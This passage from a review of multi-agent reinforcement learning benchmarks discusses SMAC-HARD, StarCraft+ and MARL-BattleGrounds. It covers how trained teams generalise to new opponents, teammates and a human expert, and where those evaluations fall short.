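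The other test measures whether agents trained on the old script can cope with new ones. Deng and colleagues trained teams on the original SMAC for 10 million steps and then tested them on SMAC-HARD without further training. On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms in this test won a battle. The table compares these win rates with those of teams trained on SMAC-HARD from the start.

| Map | QMIX, trained on old script | QMIX, trained on new scripts | MAPPO, trained on old script | MAPPO, trained on new scripts |
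|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM | 0% | 99% | 0% | 33% |
| so_many_banelings | 0% | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| 25m | 0% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0% | 68% | 0% | 57% |
| 2s3z | 5% | 41% | 12% | 87% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 53% | 34% | 54% | 94% |

The new opponents are beatable on maps such as MMM, so the teams scored zero there because of what they had learned, not because the battles were impossible. The three maps with Stalkers against Zealots were an exception. MAPPO's win rate rose from 41 per cent against three Zealots to 45 against four and 54 against five, and QPLEX's rose from 36 to 51 to 86. Deng and colleagues think that teams can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively, which works only against the old script, whereas beating five requires kiting, which works against most opponents. A harder map can therefore teach a more general skill.

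The size of the drop is still somewhat suspicious. All four algorithms fell to zero on 2s_vs_1sc, where the enemy is a single stationary structure and a new script can change little except which of the two Stalkers it shoots. SMAC-HARD also rebuilt the maps for two players and rewrote the code that carries out actions, which may explain part of the drop. Running the old script in the new environment would show whether it does.

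The algorithms ran with their default settings, which suited some of them badly. After training on 3m, one of the easiest maps, QPLEX won 4 per cent of its battles there. Averaged over all 23 maps, teams trained on SMAC-HARD won 59 per cent of battles with LDSA, a method that assigns agents to subtasks, 58 with QMIX, 57 with MAPPO, 37 with HAPPO and 33 with QPLEX. These win rates leave much more room for improvement than those on SMAC, but the top three are too close to rank.

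*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the script with other learning algorithms. In its paired mode, two teams learn at the same time by playing each other. In its mixed mode, one team learns against nine fixed opponents (eight trained teams and the built-in script), one of which is chosen at random for each battle. Because the opponents are learned, the results don't directly measure how much performance drops from one script to several.

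In the mixed mode, the best of eight algorithms, an actor-critic method called DOP, won about 80 per cent of battles on average over ten maps. On 5m_vs_6m none passed 50 per cent, whereas Hu and colleagues had reached 90 per cent with QMIX and VDN against the script. But the mixed-mode runs lasted only 2 million steps, so the opponent was not the only difference. The paired mode gives a better idea of how weak the script is. Li and colleagues gave COMA, the weakest algorithm in their tests on equal armies, one extra Marine on 5m_vs_6m. Almost every algorithm then failed against it, although algorithms routinely beat the script with fewer units.

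In the paired mode, every win for one side is a loss for the other. When all the algorithms play each other with equal armies, their average win rate can't exceed 50 per cent, however good they become. A win rate of 55 per cent there may therefore reflect more skill than 95 per cent on SMAC.

Li and colleagues also found that teams trained in either mode won more often against teams trained only on the script than script-trained teams did, with the paired mode slightly ahead of the mixed one. They present this as evidence of better play against unseen opponents. This evidence is more convincing for the paired mode, because the mixed-mode teams had already practised against fixed teams that may have been much like those in the test.

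A single learned opponent does not solve the problem. *MARL-BattleGrounds* recounts that in Google Research Football, an agent trained against a frozen earlier agent learned to beat it but played poorly against the game's own bot. A pool of opponents is safer, and researchers have begun to extend existing pools. *SLICR* (2026) adds frozen VDN, QMIX and QTRAN teams to SMAC-HARD.

### MARL-BattleGrounds

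*MARL-BattleGrounds*, which appeared in October 2026, changes the maps, the opponents and the teammates within one game. Two teams of five fight in an arena with obstacles that block sight. A kill earns one point, or two if the victim dies at its own end, and dead agents return after a few time steps, which the game calls ticks. The first team to reach 20 points with more points than its opponent wins. Each team in the tournament has one agent of each class:

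| Class | Health | Ordinary role | Special ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 80 | Strong attacks from a distance; raises nearby allies' damage by 15% | Raises its own damage by half for 5 ticks |
| Warrior | 200 | Reduces damage to nearby allies by 15% | Charges a distant enemy, then stuns and slows it |
| Hunter | 100 | Sees farthest and slows enemies | Stuns an enemy for 4 ticks, unless somebody damages it |
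| Rogue | 100 | Moves 30% faster than the others | Hits hard and halves the target's healing |
| Priest | 100 | Heals, but can't attack | Restores one ally to full health |

Many abilities are useful only if teammates respond to them. If the Hunter stuns an enemy, for example, its teammates have to stop shooting at it. By contrast, a Marine's shot in SMAC does the same damage whatever the other Marines do.

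The game has 52 maps. Researchers train on 42, choose between versions of their agents on five, and run the tournament on the last five. Each entrant's training must fit within 255 million game steps and eight hours on one graphics card. Every pair of entrants plays 200 games, swapping ends halfway, and the results become Elo ratings like those of chess players. If one entrant's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins, leaving out draws, is

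$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The average rating is fixed at 1,200, so a rating shows only how an entrant compares with the rest of the field. From January 2027, the organisers plan to add challengers every month and release every entrant for others to train against. A team that has only learned to exploit its predecessors should then lose its place in the ranking.

#### The first ranking

The first nine entrants were three scripts and six learned teams: QMIX, a form of VDN, and IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory. In training, the learned teams played 60 per cent of their games against their current selves, 20 per cent against saved copies of themselves, 15 per cent against fixed MAPPO teams and 5 per cent against two of the three scripts.

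After 40 million training steps, more than most SMAC studies use, all six learned teams still lost to the scripts, but after 250 million all six ranked above them. Recurrent IPPO came first with 1,441 points, equivalent to winning about 80 per cent of decisive games against an average entrant. It won 579 of its 600 games against the scripts.

The confidence intervals reflect how much the ratings would vary if the same trained teams played again, which is less than they would vary if the teams were retrained. IPPO's lead over MAPPO goes against the usual expectation that using central information in training helps, but it could be luck because each algorithm had only one final run.

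#### Positions no entrant could win

The benchmark also has eight endgame puzzles. In each, the team starts close to losing and has to beat a scripted opponent within 5 to 10 ticks. The designers checked that each puzzle can be solved. In one of them, the Hunter has to stun the enemy Rogue and then hold its fire, while the Priest, with one health point left, keeps healing the Hunter, which acts as bait.

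Each of the nine entrants played every puzzle 256 times, and together they won 23 of 18,432 games. None won any puzzle significantly more often than a team that acted at random. In five of the puzzles, nearly every loss came within two ticks, usually because an enemy immediately killed the weakest teammate.

The learned teams had already faced the puzzles' scripted opponents in training, so unfamiliar positions are a more likely cause of their failure than unfamiliar opponents. Because every entrant failed, the puzzles can't rank them. Easier puzzles, or ones that give partial credit, would show whether any algorithm comes closer to a solution than the others.

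#### Measures of teamwork

*MARL-BattleGrounds* can record 11,192 numbers per game, most of them about who did what to whom. It tests which of 138 team measures rose or fell with teams' ratings. Higher-rated teams died less often, stood closer together and wasted less healing on allies who were already healthy. They didn't kill faster or attack at the same moment more often.

These patterns are plausible, but about seven of the 138 measures would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After the makers corrected for this, only one trend remained. The three lowest-rated entrants, all of them scripts, got 14 per cent of their kills from the Warrior's charge, while the others got 3 to 4 per cent. This trend therefore reflects a difference between hand-written and learned play, and it doesn't help explain why one learned team is better than another. Nine entrants are too few to support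 much more, but the monthly tournament could supply more data if enough people enter it.

#### Strangers on the team

The cross-play test replaced one member of the recurrent IPPO team with the agent of the same class from one of five other learned teams, which gave 25 combinations across the five classes. Each mixed team played all nine entrants 200 times. With 24 of the 25 replacements, the team did worse by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. With four of them, the team, which had won the tournament, lost more games than it won. The Mage and the Priest were the hardest to replace.

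The other four agents hardly adjusted, standing within 0.12 map units of their usual positions on an arena 20 units long. Relative to the damage they took, 19 of the 20 strangers in other roles received less healing from the Priest than the agents they replaced. The farther a stranger stood from its teammates, the more points the team lost, which makes sense because the protective effects and heals work only at short range.

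This looks very different from IPPO's result on HeMAC, possibly because agents in *MARL-BattleGrounds* depend on each other's exact positions and timing, while a Quadcopter mainly needs to know where the target is. But every stranger came from a team with a lower rating than recurrent IPPO, so some of the loss may come from weaker play rather than mismatched conventions. Swapping in an agent from a second recurrent IPPO run, with similar skill but a different training history, would separate the two effects.

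#### One human expert

The benchmark's lead game developer, who has played similar games for over 20 years, won all three games against recurrent IPPO, 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. The main difference was timing. The developer used 89 per cent of special abilities within four ticks of a teammate's, compared with 57 per cent for IPPO and about 60 per cent expected by chance. IPPO's Mage also used its damage boost 16 times, each time with no enemy within reach.

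The developer controlled all five agents, which is closer to a central controller than to a team whose members must decide separately, as IPPO's agents did. The game was also turn-based for the developer, who had unlimited time to think. The results show that much better play is possible in this game, but not how much of the gap decentralised agents could close.

In three further games, the developer played the Mage beside four IPPO agents and won two. The scores were within the normal range for a team of only IPPO agents. But the developer gave the partnership the lowest possible mark, 1 out of 7, for fluency, trust and predictability. The developer also reported adapting to the agents but said they did not adapt in return. On a scale from 0 to 100, the developer rated the workload 57.5 when playing with the agents and 22.5 when playing against them. These results agree with the Hanabi ratings,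 but they come from one person, who designed the game and knew what the agents lacked. Ordinary players might have rated the agents differently.

The researchers had not released the code when the paper appeared, but promised to do so once a venue accepts the paper. Until then, other researchers can't rerun the tournament or test the winning team with unfamiliar agents of their own.
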